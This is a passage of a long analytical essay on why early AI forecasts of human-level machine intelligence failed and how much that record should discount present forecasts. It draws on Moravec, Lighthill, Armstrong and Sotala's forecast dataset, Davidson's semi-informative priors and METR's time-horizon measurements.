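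This is a strong objection, and it shows that researchers lacked a method as well as speed. But researchers find methods by trial and error, and someone who waits two days for each picture can't try many. Moravec had argued similarly that more computing power would let people compare rival schemes by experiment. The training figures support him, since a method that learns from examples needs far more computing to learn than to handle a single case.

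Moravec was too optimistic in 1976 when he thought the gap could close in a decade, because the money available for each machine fell almost as fast as computers improved. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) writes that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. His chart shows their computers reaching about a million instructions a second around 1960 and rising well above that only in the 1990s. Concentrating the equipment in fewer laboratories would not have helped much. In a reply to critics for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he estimated that giving all the field's equipment to 1% of its laboratories would have gained them about seven years.

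His estimate of the brain's computing power also changed. His earlier figure of a million PDP-10s, at about a million instructions per second each, comes to a trillion instructions per second. His later figure was a hundred times higher, which is why he could still describe the personal computers of 1999 as a million times too weak. An estimate that changes by a factor of a hundred is a poor basis for predicting a date, but it is good enough to show that the computers of 1960 were far too weak.

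If programmers had had today's computers, Simon and Newell's chess prediction would very probably have come true by 1967, because they already knew how to search a game tree. Translation researchers with the same computers would still have needed an enormous amount of machine-readable text and a way to make a machine learn a language.

Good's 1962 figures, 10 billion neurons and electronic components a million times as fast as a neuron, were enough for a rough estimate of the gap between computers and the brain. By those figures, a computer that did one thing at a time could do the work of at most a million neurons, so it was at least 10,000 times too slow. The Dartmouth applicants had said their computers might be too weak, but they considered programming the bigger obstacle.

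### Everyday knowledge

The mistranslation of the Russian word for "cell" shows a problem that speed alone could not fix. The same word can mean a cage, and another Russian word can mean tissue or fabric. A reader who knows that biologists grow cells in the laboratory can tell which meaning is right, but a program without that knowledge has to guess. In a 1964 paper that ALPAC quotes, Victor Yngve of MIT wrote that work on translation had hit a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand the text. He told the committee separately that he was convinced fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but that nobody could say how soon researchers would have the knowledge it required.

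For a while, researchers thought they might have found a way past the barrier. Terry Winograd's thesis at MIT described a program that carried out commands involving coloured blocks on an imaginary table, answered questions about what it had done and asked about ambiguous instructions. Some people who had been losing faith in the field became optimistic again.

Lighthill admired the thesis but doubted that the method would extend to larger subjects. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about blocks. As the subject widens, the program has to consider more combinations of facts. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs, and a hundred thousand form about five billion, not counting larger combinations.

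McCarthy replied that Lighthill had missed the underlying difficulty, which was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. He wrote that most AI researchers thought they needed more progress on this before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves. That was a sensible order of work, but researchers later reversed it with language models, which develop their representations during training.

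A shortage of facts was arguably never the whole problem. Doug Lenat and his colleagues spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand without producing human-level machine intelligence. A machine also has to find the few facts that matter in a given situation and cope with cases nobody thought to write down.

Even a complete encyclopedia of everyday facts would not have made the forecasts of 1957 or 1960 come true, because no machine at the time could have stored it. JOHNNIAC's entire memory, including its drums, could hold about 11,000 words of ordinary English. But by 1960 Bar-Hillel had already published the argument that machines needed such knowledge, seven years before Minsky wrote that he was convinced of his forecast.

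### Perception and movement

Seeing and moving take far more computation than formal reasoning (Moravec's paradox). The usual explanation is that animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight and movement. Both use much of the brain, but people are hardly aware of the work involved. Formal reasoning is recent and slow, and people notice every step, so they mistake it for the hardest thing the brain does.

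In 1972 Lighthill reported that robots needed a discouraging amount of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes against a plain background. Coordinating a mechanical hand and eye had also proved very difficult, even at a level he compared to what an octopus can learn. Nearly twenty years later, in *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) still compared the best computer-controlled robots to the simpler invertebrates.

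Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* attributes part of the failure to the limits of existing hardware. Eyes and ears process megabytes of raw data every second, and a single megabyte is about fifteen times what JOHNNIAC's memory could hold. He grants that one could plausibly think the hardware was sufficient for reasoning, but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing".

Perception mattered even in chess. Adriaan de Groot, the chess psychologist to whom Simon had written in 1956, found that strong players differed from weaker ones in their memory for positions, not in how many positions they examined. After seeing a position for a few seconds, grandmasters could reproduce it perfectly, while weaker players did noticeably worse. Newell and Simon described this result in 1964, three years before the deadline for their prediction of a computer champion. They called perception a "possibly important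 aspect" of chess but left it aside because their own study gave no direct evidence about it.

Yet the difficulty of perception and movement cannot explain why forecasts about intellectual work alone failed. A machine could have matched humans at such work without being able to see or handle objects. Machine translation, for example, stalled even though a translation program needs no camera or hands.

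Perfect mechanical eyes and hands would have brought Simon closer in 1960 to a machine that could do any work, but the machine would still have lacked the judgement for most jobs. He had less excuse than most for underestimating the difficulty of perception and allowing only twenty years for it, since his letter to de Groot and his 1960 essay had both treated it as especially hard to reproduce.

### Rules written by hand

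A symbolic AI program can do only what its programmers write as rules. A small team can write the rules for a task that needs a few dozen. Ordinary language and sight involve too many regularities for any team to write down, and people follow most of them without being able to state them. A learning program instead adjusts its own settings until its answers fit a large number of examples.

The chess programs of 1972 still relied heavily on human judgment. A typical program scored positions much as Samuel's checkers program did, but its programmers had chosen the weights as well as the features. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence came from people and that the computer supplied speed and reliability. He found that chess programmers did not consider learning applicable to chess.

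The advantage of learning over hand-designed structure has surprised specialists even recently. New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing elegant structures to build into his programs. In early 2021 a simple system outperformed his programs because it had used far more computing power in training. He spent an afternoon in shock, and later found that Moravec had made a similar argument about computing power in 1976.

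Hand-written rules often worked better than learning on the founders' computers, so it would be unfair to attribute their choice of the wrong method to stubbornness. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec wrote that hand-crafted programs gave the best results at a million instructions a second, but that at a hundred million, a program could weigh so many possibilities that learning adjusted it better than an overburdened programmer could. In 1972, learning to recognise words from many speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Programs that read printed text still used hand-made detectors for parts of letters at the end of the 1980s.

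Researchers went further than the evidence required, though. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing, although the proofs covered only simple networks. In 1975 Newell and Simon claimed that any system with general intelligence would turn out, when analyzed, to be a system that manipulates symbols. People who believed this had little reason to keep supporting other approaches.

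Learning alone would not have made the forecasts come true. A team that knew in 1957 how to train a modern language model would have needed 800 billion years of computing and would have had nowhere to store the training text. The need for learning was also the hardest cause of failure to foresee. Even Shannon, who was open to very different machines, expected simulated nerve nets to achieve little for a decade or two.

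### The incentive to promise

Some people in the field thought that money had encouraged the exaggeration. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Lighthill wrote that where military agencies paid for research, scientists commonly avoided disagreeing in public, in the hope of increasing the total funding available. A sponsor who heard no disagreement could easily have taken a bold forecast for the view of the whole field.

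The written record supports this explanation less than one might expect. The 1955 grant application was written to request money, yet it is the most cautious document in the table. The boldest forecasts appeared in an after-dinner address, a book on management and a textbook. Minsky's came when, by Moravec's account, defence funding was lavish. Winston did not say which years he meant, but his remark fits leaner periods better.

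Some evidence also suggests that the optimism was sincere. McCarthy bet £250, which he later lost, that chess programs would improve on their amateur standard by 1978. People who exaggerate for a sponsor do not usually stake their own money on their claims.

Incentives may have affected who made forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how fast the field would move towards human-level machine intelligence. He suggests that sceptical researchers may have had less motivation to write about the subject. If so, the famous forecasts overstate how hopeful the field was, which would fit Michie's poll.

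Disappointed sponsors were slow to cut funding, and accounts differ on how severe the cuts were. A textbook quoted by Muehlhauser says the American government cancelled all its funding for translation projects after 1966. But Nelson (1967), in Science, listed the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions that still had projects, and Pangeanic's *alpac report* also says that research did not stop completely. The ALPAC committee had not wanted the whole subject to lose support. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on research into computers and language, partly because experiments with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive".

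In Britain, Lighthill's survey contributed to a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. By the time it appeared, Simon's ten-year deadline had passed and Minsky's textbook was several years old. When Simon and Minsky made their forecasts, nobody in AI had yet seen a sponsor withdraw because the predicted machines had not been built.

Better incentives would have produced fewer bold forecasts, or more carefully qualified ones, but they would not have brought human-level machines sooner. Sponsors could at least allow for the incentive to make bold forecasts without understanding the research, as Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation had done with his "modest gamble" on Dartmouth.

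## Whether past failure is a reason to discount forecasts made now

People who work on AI still forecast human-level machine intelligence within decades. A common reply is that the field's founders did the same and were wrong. This reply can be written as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Experts in AI forecast human-level machines within a few decades.
2. They were wrong.
3. Forecasts made now are of the same kind.
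4. So forecasts made now deserve less weight than their authors' expertise would otherwise earn them.

To discount a forecast here means to give it less weight because similar forecasts failed. One can do this without believing that human-level machines are impossible.

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives one of the best recent arguments for discounting current forecasts because earlier ones failed. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a cycle of "springs", when forecasts are bold and funding is plentiful, and "winters", when optimism and funding decline. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a simple neural network, the perceptron, to walk, talk, write and be conscious of its existence. Simon and Minsky made their forecasts in the 1960s, and funding fell in the 1970s. Another boom began in the early 1980s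 and collapsed by the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, the field was so out of favour that she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She thought in 2021 that the cycle would probably continue. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is another well-known sceptic of AI forecasts, though he has published forecasts of his own.

### How many experts, and how many failures?

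Mitchell's list of early optimists includes Claude Shannon, whom Muehlhauser counts among the doubters. She quotes him in 1961 as confidently expecting something not too far from the robots of science fiction "within a matter of 10 or 15 years". That forecast had failed by 1976. But also in 1961, he expressed doubts about the computers of the day. He may have been hopeful about robots but doubtful about machine thought, or he may have been inconsistent. Either way, a writer who uses only one quotation per expert can present him as an optimist or a doubter, depending on which quotation they choose.

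Michie's 1972 poll suggests that the experts as a whole were less hopeful than the famous ones. So the premise is true of some of the most prominent experts, and applying it to "the experts" without qualification would be misleading.

The claim that experts have repeatedly made this mistake is also doubtful. Mitchell's cycle combines forecasts with funding and general excitement, which were not always about the same thing. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which companies wanted for narrow commercial jobs. A search of the literature found only three individual forecasts of human-level machine intelligence published between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Historians also disagree about when the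 winters were. Some date the first to about 1973, while Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

The record therefore contains one well-documented burst of failed forecasts, from the late 1950s to about 1970, and later disappointments about other things. That is still evidence against forecasts made now, but it is much weaker than if researchers had made the same failed forecast continually since the 1950s.

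Nobody seriously disputes that the early dated forecasts failed, though some of the forecasters had claimed much more confidence than others.

### The collected forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to replace anecdotes with data. They used 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, from a collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, had commissioned. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, usually the date the person named or the middle of the range.

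The predicted years varied widely, and two forecasts were often fifty years apart. Forecasters were more consistent about how long the wait would be. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). The waits in the 15 forecasts that had already failed were similar. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from non-expert forecasts and from those that had already failed.

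Half of that conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person had arrived at the forecast, where "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. Five people, including I. J. Good, Moravec and Brooks, had entries in both the expert and non-expert groups. The journalist Brad Darrach, who published the quotation that Minsky denied, was classed as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake, but the 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the claim, and people citing either paper may not know about the correction.

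Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecasters' occupations. The "AGI researchers" are people working explicitly on artificial general intelligence, a machine with general rather than specialised abilities.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
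| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. The people most committed to building such a machine expected it soonest. That could be because they know more about it, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose the work. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or which group is more accurate.

The resemblance to the failed forecasts doesn't depend on the faulty column, but it proves less than it seems to. No machine had reached human level by 2012, so every forecast in the collection had either failed, however good the reasoning behind it, or was still undecided. The resemblance shows that people in 1970 and people in 2010 predicted similar waiting times. This gives some support to a discount, because if forecasters say "about twenty years" regardless of the state of the field, a listener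 learns very little about the field from hearing it.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check placed its arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so there is little evidence for this idea.

### Five statements out of 65

The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from Grace's group AI Impacts, is a cleaned version of the same collection. The group removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's opinion, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and statements about something other than general AI. It also added a few forecasts that the collectors had missed. These changes reduced the collection from 95 entries to 65.

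Muehlhauser sorted these 65 forecasts into four categories: 5 by the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971; 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s; 23 from interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012; and 29 "other". Those numbers add up to 75. He also writes that the first three categories make up about 70% of the collection. They total 46, which is 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75. The 29 is therefore probably a mistake for 19, which would make both the total and the percentage correct.

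Anyone who cites this collection as proof that AI forecasts fail has only five statements from the founding period to rely on. Another three date from 1971 to 1992, and the remaining 57 are later. Of all the forecasts that give a year by which AI would probably exist, half give 2037 or later, so most of the collection can't yet have failed.

AI Impacts counts six pre-1980 forecasts in its collection (the sixth is presumably one of Moravec's), and all six predicted a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it about once in 64 times. So the founders were probably bolder than later forecasters, and their record may exaggerate how wrong a typical later forecast will be.

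### Which forecasts people hear about

People who volunteer a forecast are an unrepresentative sample of people who have an opinion. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later. For example, the median forecast was 2062 among the AI researchers Kruel interviewed and 2051 in comparable public statements. The comparison is rough, and only about half the surveys gave later dates, while the rest gave about the same dates as the statements. But this is the most direct evidence for a discount in the literature, because it applies to statements made now and does not depend on what Simon said in 1957.

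Of the published forecasts, people are more likely to remember the bold ones that failed, because they make good stories. A researcher who said in 1965 only that the subject was difficult gave later writers nothing to quote. Forecasts that were too pessimistic, such as David Levy's doubts about computer chess in the 1970s, also get less attention in this debate. A list that included them would suggest that people are bad at predicting the timing of AI progress, but it would show less clearly whether they tend to expect it too early or too late.

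In a review of long-range forecasting in general, Open Philanthropy found the same habit: writers argue that it can or can't be done by listing old forecasts that look prescient or silly. Open Philanthropy looked for a better way to settle the question but had little success, partly because old forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

MIRI's contractors collected the forecasts that were easy for them to find, including many by people in circles close to MIRI. Muehlhauser thinks that researchers with different acquaintances might have collected quite a different set, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in this one.

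### Are present forecasts of the same kind?

Research on expert judgement offers the best support for treating past failure as a reason to discount forecasts made now. The psychologist James Shanteau listed the conditions in which experts do well or badly, and Armstrong and Sotala apply his list to AI. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, where they can split the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. They do badly on unique tasks without feedback. The first arrival of human-level machine intelligence is a unique event, and a forecaster who names a date thirty years off gets feedback too late to learn from it. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one condition, the expectation of some errors, is clearly in the forecasters' favour.

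All of this applied to Simon as much as it does to forecasters today. Knowing how to build a program doesn't give a person practice in predicting when inventions will arrive. But the list also describes how a forecaster can do better, by splitting the problem up, building a model that other people can check, and testing it with short-range forecasts. The founders did hardly any of this. People who forecast from measured trends do more of it, and to that extent their forecasts differ in kind from the founders'.

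Mitchell gives a separate reason for thinking that little has changed, arguing that researchers still commit four fallacies. Two are the first-step fallacy and the assumption that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Researchers also assume that intelligence depends on the brain and not on the rest of the body. And they describe programs in words that overstate their abilities, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. Naming a routine UNDERSTAND does not show that it understands anything, so McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests, since a program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting quirks in the questions.

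These are good warnings, but they criticise the reasoning behind a forecast. A forecast that rests on a fallacy can be rejected for that reason alone, and the failures of the 1960s add little to the case against it. The warnings don't apply to forecasts that avoid these fallacies, which leaves only the general track record to count against them. Some of Mitchell's examples also soon became dated. In 2021 she listed conversational companions among the technologies that had turned out much harder than many people expected, and within two years chatbots were in everyday use.

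The answer probably depends on a distinction that Armstrong and Sotala draw between grind and insight. Grind is work that will succeed if people put in enough effort and money, and outsiders can often estimate how long it will take. Even the release dates of video games, which involve plenty of creative work, are seldom absurdly wrong. Insight means a new idea, and nobody knows how to schedule one. Mathematicians rarely forecast when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. McCarthy made the same distinction in a 1977 remark that Muehlhauser quotes. He said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

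The founders expected human-level AI to require only more work on known methods, but it turned out to need new ideas. Many later forecasters have made the same assumption by reasoning that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed. Armstrong and Sotala accept such arguments only from someone who has shown that no new insight is necessary, and they found that forecasters often skip this step. Readers who think the main ideas are already in place therefore have reason to treat present forecasts differently from Simon's, but those who think at least one big idea is missing should treat them the same way.

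### How large should the discount be?

The size of the discount depends on what one assumes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a listener in the 1950s thinks there is a 0.7 chance that AI experts are reliable forecasters. Each forecast has a 0.6 chance of coming true if they are reliable and a 0.05 chance if they aren't. Then one forecast fails.

1. The chance that the experts are reliable and the forecast fails is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.
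2. The chance that they are unreliable and it fails is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285.
3. The total chance of a failure is 0.565, of which the reliable experts account for 0.28. So the chance that they are reliable is now 0.28 ÷ 0.565, or about 0.50.

Repeating the calculation for further failures gives the following.

| Independent failures | Chance that the experts are reliable | Chance that their next forecast comes true |
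|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Three failed forecasts are strong evidence against the reliability of expert forecasts only if the failures are independent. If three experts all relied on the same few programs, and those programs turned out to be poor evidence about intelligence in general, all three forecasts would fail together. Someone who knew of one failure would learn almost nothing from the other two, so the three would count as about one, and the chance that expert forecasts are reliable would stay near 0.50. The forecasts of Simon, Newell and Minsky were close to this case.

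A forecaster who claims near certainty should lose far more credibility for a miss than one who gave a probability of 60%, which is a sound reason to judge Simon more harshly than Good. Suppose that reliable experts are right 95% of the time when they write "will". A single failure then lowers the listener's probability that the expert is reliable from 0.7 to 0.11.

The listener also has to decide whether the old failures bear on today's forecasters. Suppose there is an even chance that today's forecasters are of the same kind as three early ones who failed independently. The chance that they are reliable is 0.15 if they are of that kind and the original 0.70 if they aren't. Averaging the two gives about 0.42, so their next forecast has about a 28% chance of coming true. That is lower than the 44% that applies if the old failures are ignored, but much higher than the 13% that applies if they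 count in full.

None of these numbers is measured, and a reader who starts with less trust in experts, or who thinks unreliable experts are right by luck more often, will get different results. The example is useful because it distinguishes three things people disagree about: how much to trust experts to begin with, how many separate failures there have been, and how closely the present resembles the past.

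### Seventy years without the machine

The calculation so far is about whether to trust certain people, not about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. If a village weather forecaster turns out to be guessing, her forecast of rain tomorrow is worthless, but that isn't evidence that tomorrow will be dry. The villagers still have to judge the chance of rain from how often it rains at that time of year.

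People have tried and failed to build human-level machines since 1956, which is also direct evidence about when such machines might arrive. Tom Davidson (2021) calculated how much this failure should lower expectations in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, without using expert forecasts. He considered computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost, which is close to human-level machine intelligence.

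Davidson begins with a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this rule, someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it rose on all *N* days they watched should put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). The rule works as if the observer had seen two extra days before starting to count, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson applies it to AI by treating each year as a trial, so after *m* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*m* + 2).

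The trouble is where this starts. With no failures yet, the rule gives a 50% chance of human-level machines in the very first year and 91% within ten years. Nobody thinks ambitious research works like that. So Davidson lets the user choose the first-year chance, *p*. In the simplest version, one imagines 1/*p* earlier years, of which exactly one succeeded, and adds the real failures to them. The chance for the next year is then

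1/(1/*p* + *m*).

For example, if *p* is 1/300, we start with 300 imaginary years, one of which is a success. By 1975 there had been 19 real years of failure, so the annual chance had fallen to 1/319. The table counts from 1956, and its last column gives the chance of success in the ten years from 2026.

| First-year chance, *p* | Next-year chance in 1975 | Next-year chance in 2026 | Chance within ten years from 2026 |
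|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/21 | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/119 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/319 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1019 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Someone who began with a yearly chance of 1/2 has had to cut it by 97% after seventy years without a solution. Someone who began at 1/300 has had to cut it by only 19%, because anyone who expected the problem to take centuries would not be surprised by those seventy years. The size of the cut therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of *p*, and past failure is strong evidence only against high starting estimates that hardly anyone should have held.

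The formula also implies that people who believed Simon should have revised their estimates the most after the founders' failure. In this version of the method, a first-year chance of 1/21 means a 50% chance of success within twenty years, a milder forecast than Simon's in 1960. A person who started there should have lowered the annual chance to 1/40 by 1975 and 1/91 by 2026. People who sided with Pierce and Shannon hardly had to change their estimates, and they can't count the failure a second time to lower them further.

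Davidson similarly thinks the failure so far is not strong evidence that human-level machines are unlikely by 2036. He argues that anyone who puts the chance much below 5% must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. In 2021 his central estimate was about 8%, and he thought anything from 1% to 18% was defensible. His central estimate was higher than it would have been if he had counted only years as trials, because he also measured trials by the number of researchers and by computing power. Both were growing fast, so he expected an unusually large number of trials in the years up to 2036.

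The method faces serious objections. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation posted on the forum LessWrong, called the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson replies to such worries that the trials are only a device, and that other ways of setting up the problem, such as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, give similar answers after a few decades.

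A more damaging weakness, which Davidson lists himself, is that the method ignores evidence of how close machines are to human-level intelligence. When it counts by years, it would give the same answer for 2026 whether computers could hold a conversation or still struggled to read a typed page. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from human level. If systems have come much closer since, the same omission could make the figures too low. The result is best treated as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the technology.

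### Which past cases to compare with

To choose *p*, Davidson needed a reference class. He used four, and they disagree.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 | Most informative |
| Powerful technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
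| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative, though it has the best data |

Davidson lists eleven ambitious scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. By that standard AI is not late. But a list of achievements leaves out projects that never worked, such as the alchemists' attempts to make gold, which Dreyfus thought were the right comparison for AI. Davidson tries to allow for such failures in his cautious figure of 1/300, which gives a field a 25% chance of success within a century. He considers all four of his arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

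People who argue from the founders' failures usually have a different class in mind, that of earlier forecasts of human-level machines. None of those forecasts has come true so far, but this is not conclusive evidence against forecasts made now, because none could come true until such a machine existed.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the former journalist Dylan Matthews uses the track record of a group of people to argue for giving AI forecasters more weight. In 2015 he attended a conference where much of the talk was about the risks of powerful AI that did not exist yet, and he wrote an article worrying that this was a distraction. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. Several people he met there built successful careers on the bet that AI would matter enormously, and he has decided to take their wilder forecasts seriously, even those he still finds unlikely.

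Matthews's change of mind is honest and reasonable, but his evidence has the same weakness as the list of failed founders, because he remembers the people whose bets paid off. How good the record looks also depends on who counts as "the AI people." It looks worse if they include the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists who, as he mentions, made speculations that went badly wrong. The Extropians' mailing list was one of the places where Muehlhauser's "90s futurists" gathered, and the co-founder of MIRI was a frequent participant.

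There is no rule for choosing the correct reference class. The practical safeguard is to try several and see whether the answer changes. Here it changes a good deal, from "these forecasts never come true" to "a field like this often succeeds within a century", so a discount that depends on only one class deserves little confidence.

### What is left after a discount

Even if we accept the whole argument, a series of failed forecasts does not show whether a technology is a year away or will never arrive. Any technology that takes a long time to arrive, and that people forecast from the start, will have failed forecasts behind it. Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 was a well-known embarrassment for decades, but anyone who concluded in 1996 that it would never happen was proved wrong within about a year.

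Under Davidson's formula, with *p* at 1/300, a person in 1956 would have given a 2.1% chance that human-level machines would first appear in the ten years from 2026. A person in 2026 who knows that they haven't appeared yet should give the same ten years 2.6%. The chance of success in the next year is lower than it was in 1956, because the problem now looks harder. But the estimate for those ten years has risen because the earlier dates have been ruled out, and the probability they once had is now spread over the remaining years.

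A listener who discounts a forecast should also not give it a probability below the base rate, which is the frequency of the outcome in the reference class. In the made-up example, a listener who becomes certain that the experts are unreliable still gives their next forecast a 0.05 chance of coming true, because such things happen that often anyway. The failure of a "within ten years" forecast does not show that the machine will never be built, which would take a separate argument that it is impossible.

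Even if past failures are a reason to trust expert forecasts less, the reasons an expert gives still count. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing forecasts by people with no special knowledge by asking whether the forecast would be any more or less convincing if the Archbishop of Canterbury had made it. Applying the same test to an expert removes whatever weight came from the expert's reputation. Simon's twenty-year forecast does badly on this test because he gave readers no measurement from which they could have worked out the figure themselves. A forecast that sets out its data and assumptions would lose much less weight.

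## What forecasts made now rest on, and how well they have done

Forecasters today have measurements of AI progress that Simon and Minsky lacked. People who defend current forecasts often treat this as the whole difference, and say that the early forecasts failed only for want of evidence. One way to test that is to ask whether a forecast has four things:

- a measured trend
- a defined outcome, so that people who disagree can check it in the same way
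- stated probabilities
- a scored record, meaning that somebody has compared earlier forecasts by the same people or method with what happened

Simon's chess prediction named a defined outcome but gave no probability. Good gave odds, and RAND's 1964 panel estimated the year by which a machine would have a 50% chance of passing a fairly clear test. None of these forecasts rested on a measured trend or a record of earlier forecasts scored against outcomes.

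Some of this was unavailable in 1957, because a record takes years to build. But writing down a probability and a clear test requires no data, and Simon could have done both at the banquet. Some of the evidence against the forecasts, such as Bar-Hillel's argument about translation, was also in print at the time. So the word "only" in the defence is wrong. The rest of the defence depends on how good the new evidence is, and most of the argument is about one measure.

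### How METR builds a time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why tasks are measured by human working time. AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own, often seemed to know how to do each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together. Longer jobs have more steps, so the time a person needs predicts quite well whether an agent will succeed.

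METR builds the measure as follows.

1. It collects software and research tasks whose results it can score as success or failure.
2. It times people with the right expertise on each task, or estimates how long they would take.
3. It has an AI system attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* controls how steeply it falls.
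5. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because a task with *t* equal to *h* has a 1/(1 + 1) chance of success.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and only about 70 minutes at 80%, both from the same curve. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would care more about the 70 minutes, and even that allows one failure in five. The 12-hour figure means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like those in METR's collection that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that the model itself works for that long.

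*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table shows how many days the 50% horizon of the leading models took to double.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 (with old results for the earliest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Progress therefore looks faster in the later periods, but also because METR changed the tasks. On the new tasks, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR remeasured fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but that their difficulty is spread slightly differently.

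These figures let forecasters calculate dates in a way that nobody could in 1957. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 375 times as long, or between eight and nine doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, models would reach a one-year horizon around the end of 2027. At 131 days they would reach it around the end of 2028, and at 196 days around the middle of 2030. Anyone can check the calculation or dispute an input, which was impossible with Simon's "within twenty years".

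### Where the measurement gives out

The calculation extends the trend far past anything METR has measured reliably. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The other 26 times are estimates. In a progress report that February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of its tasks. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable.

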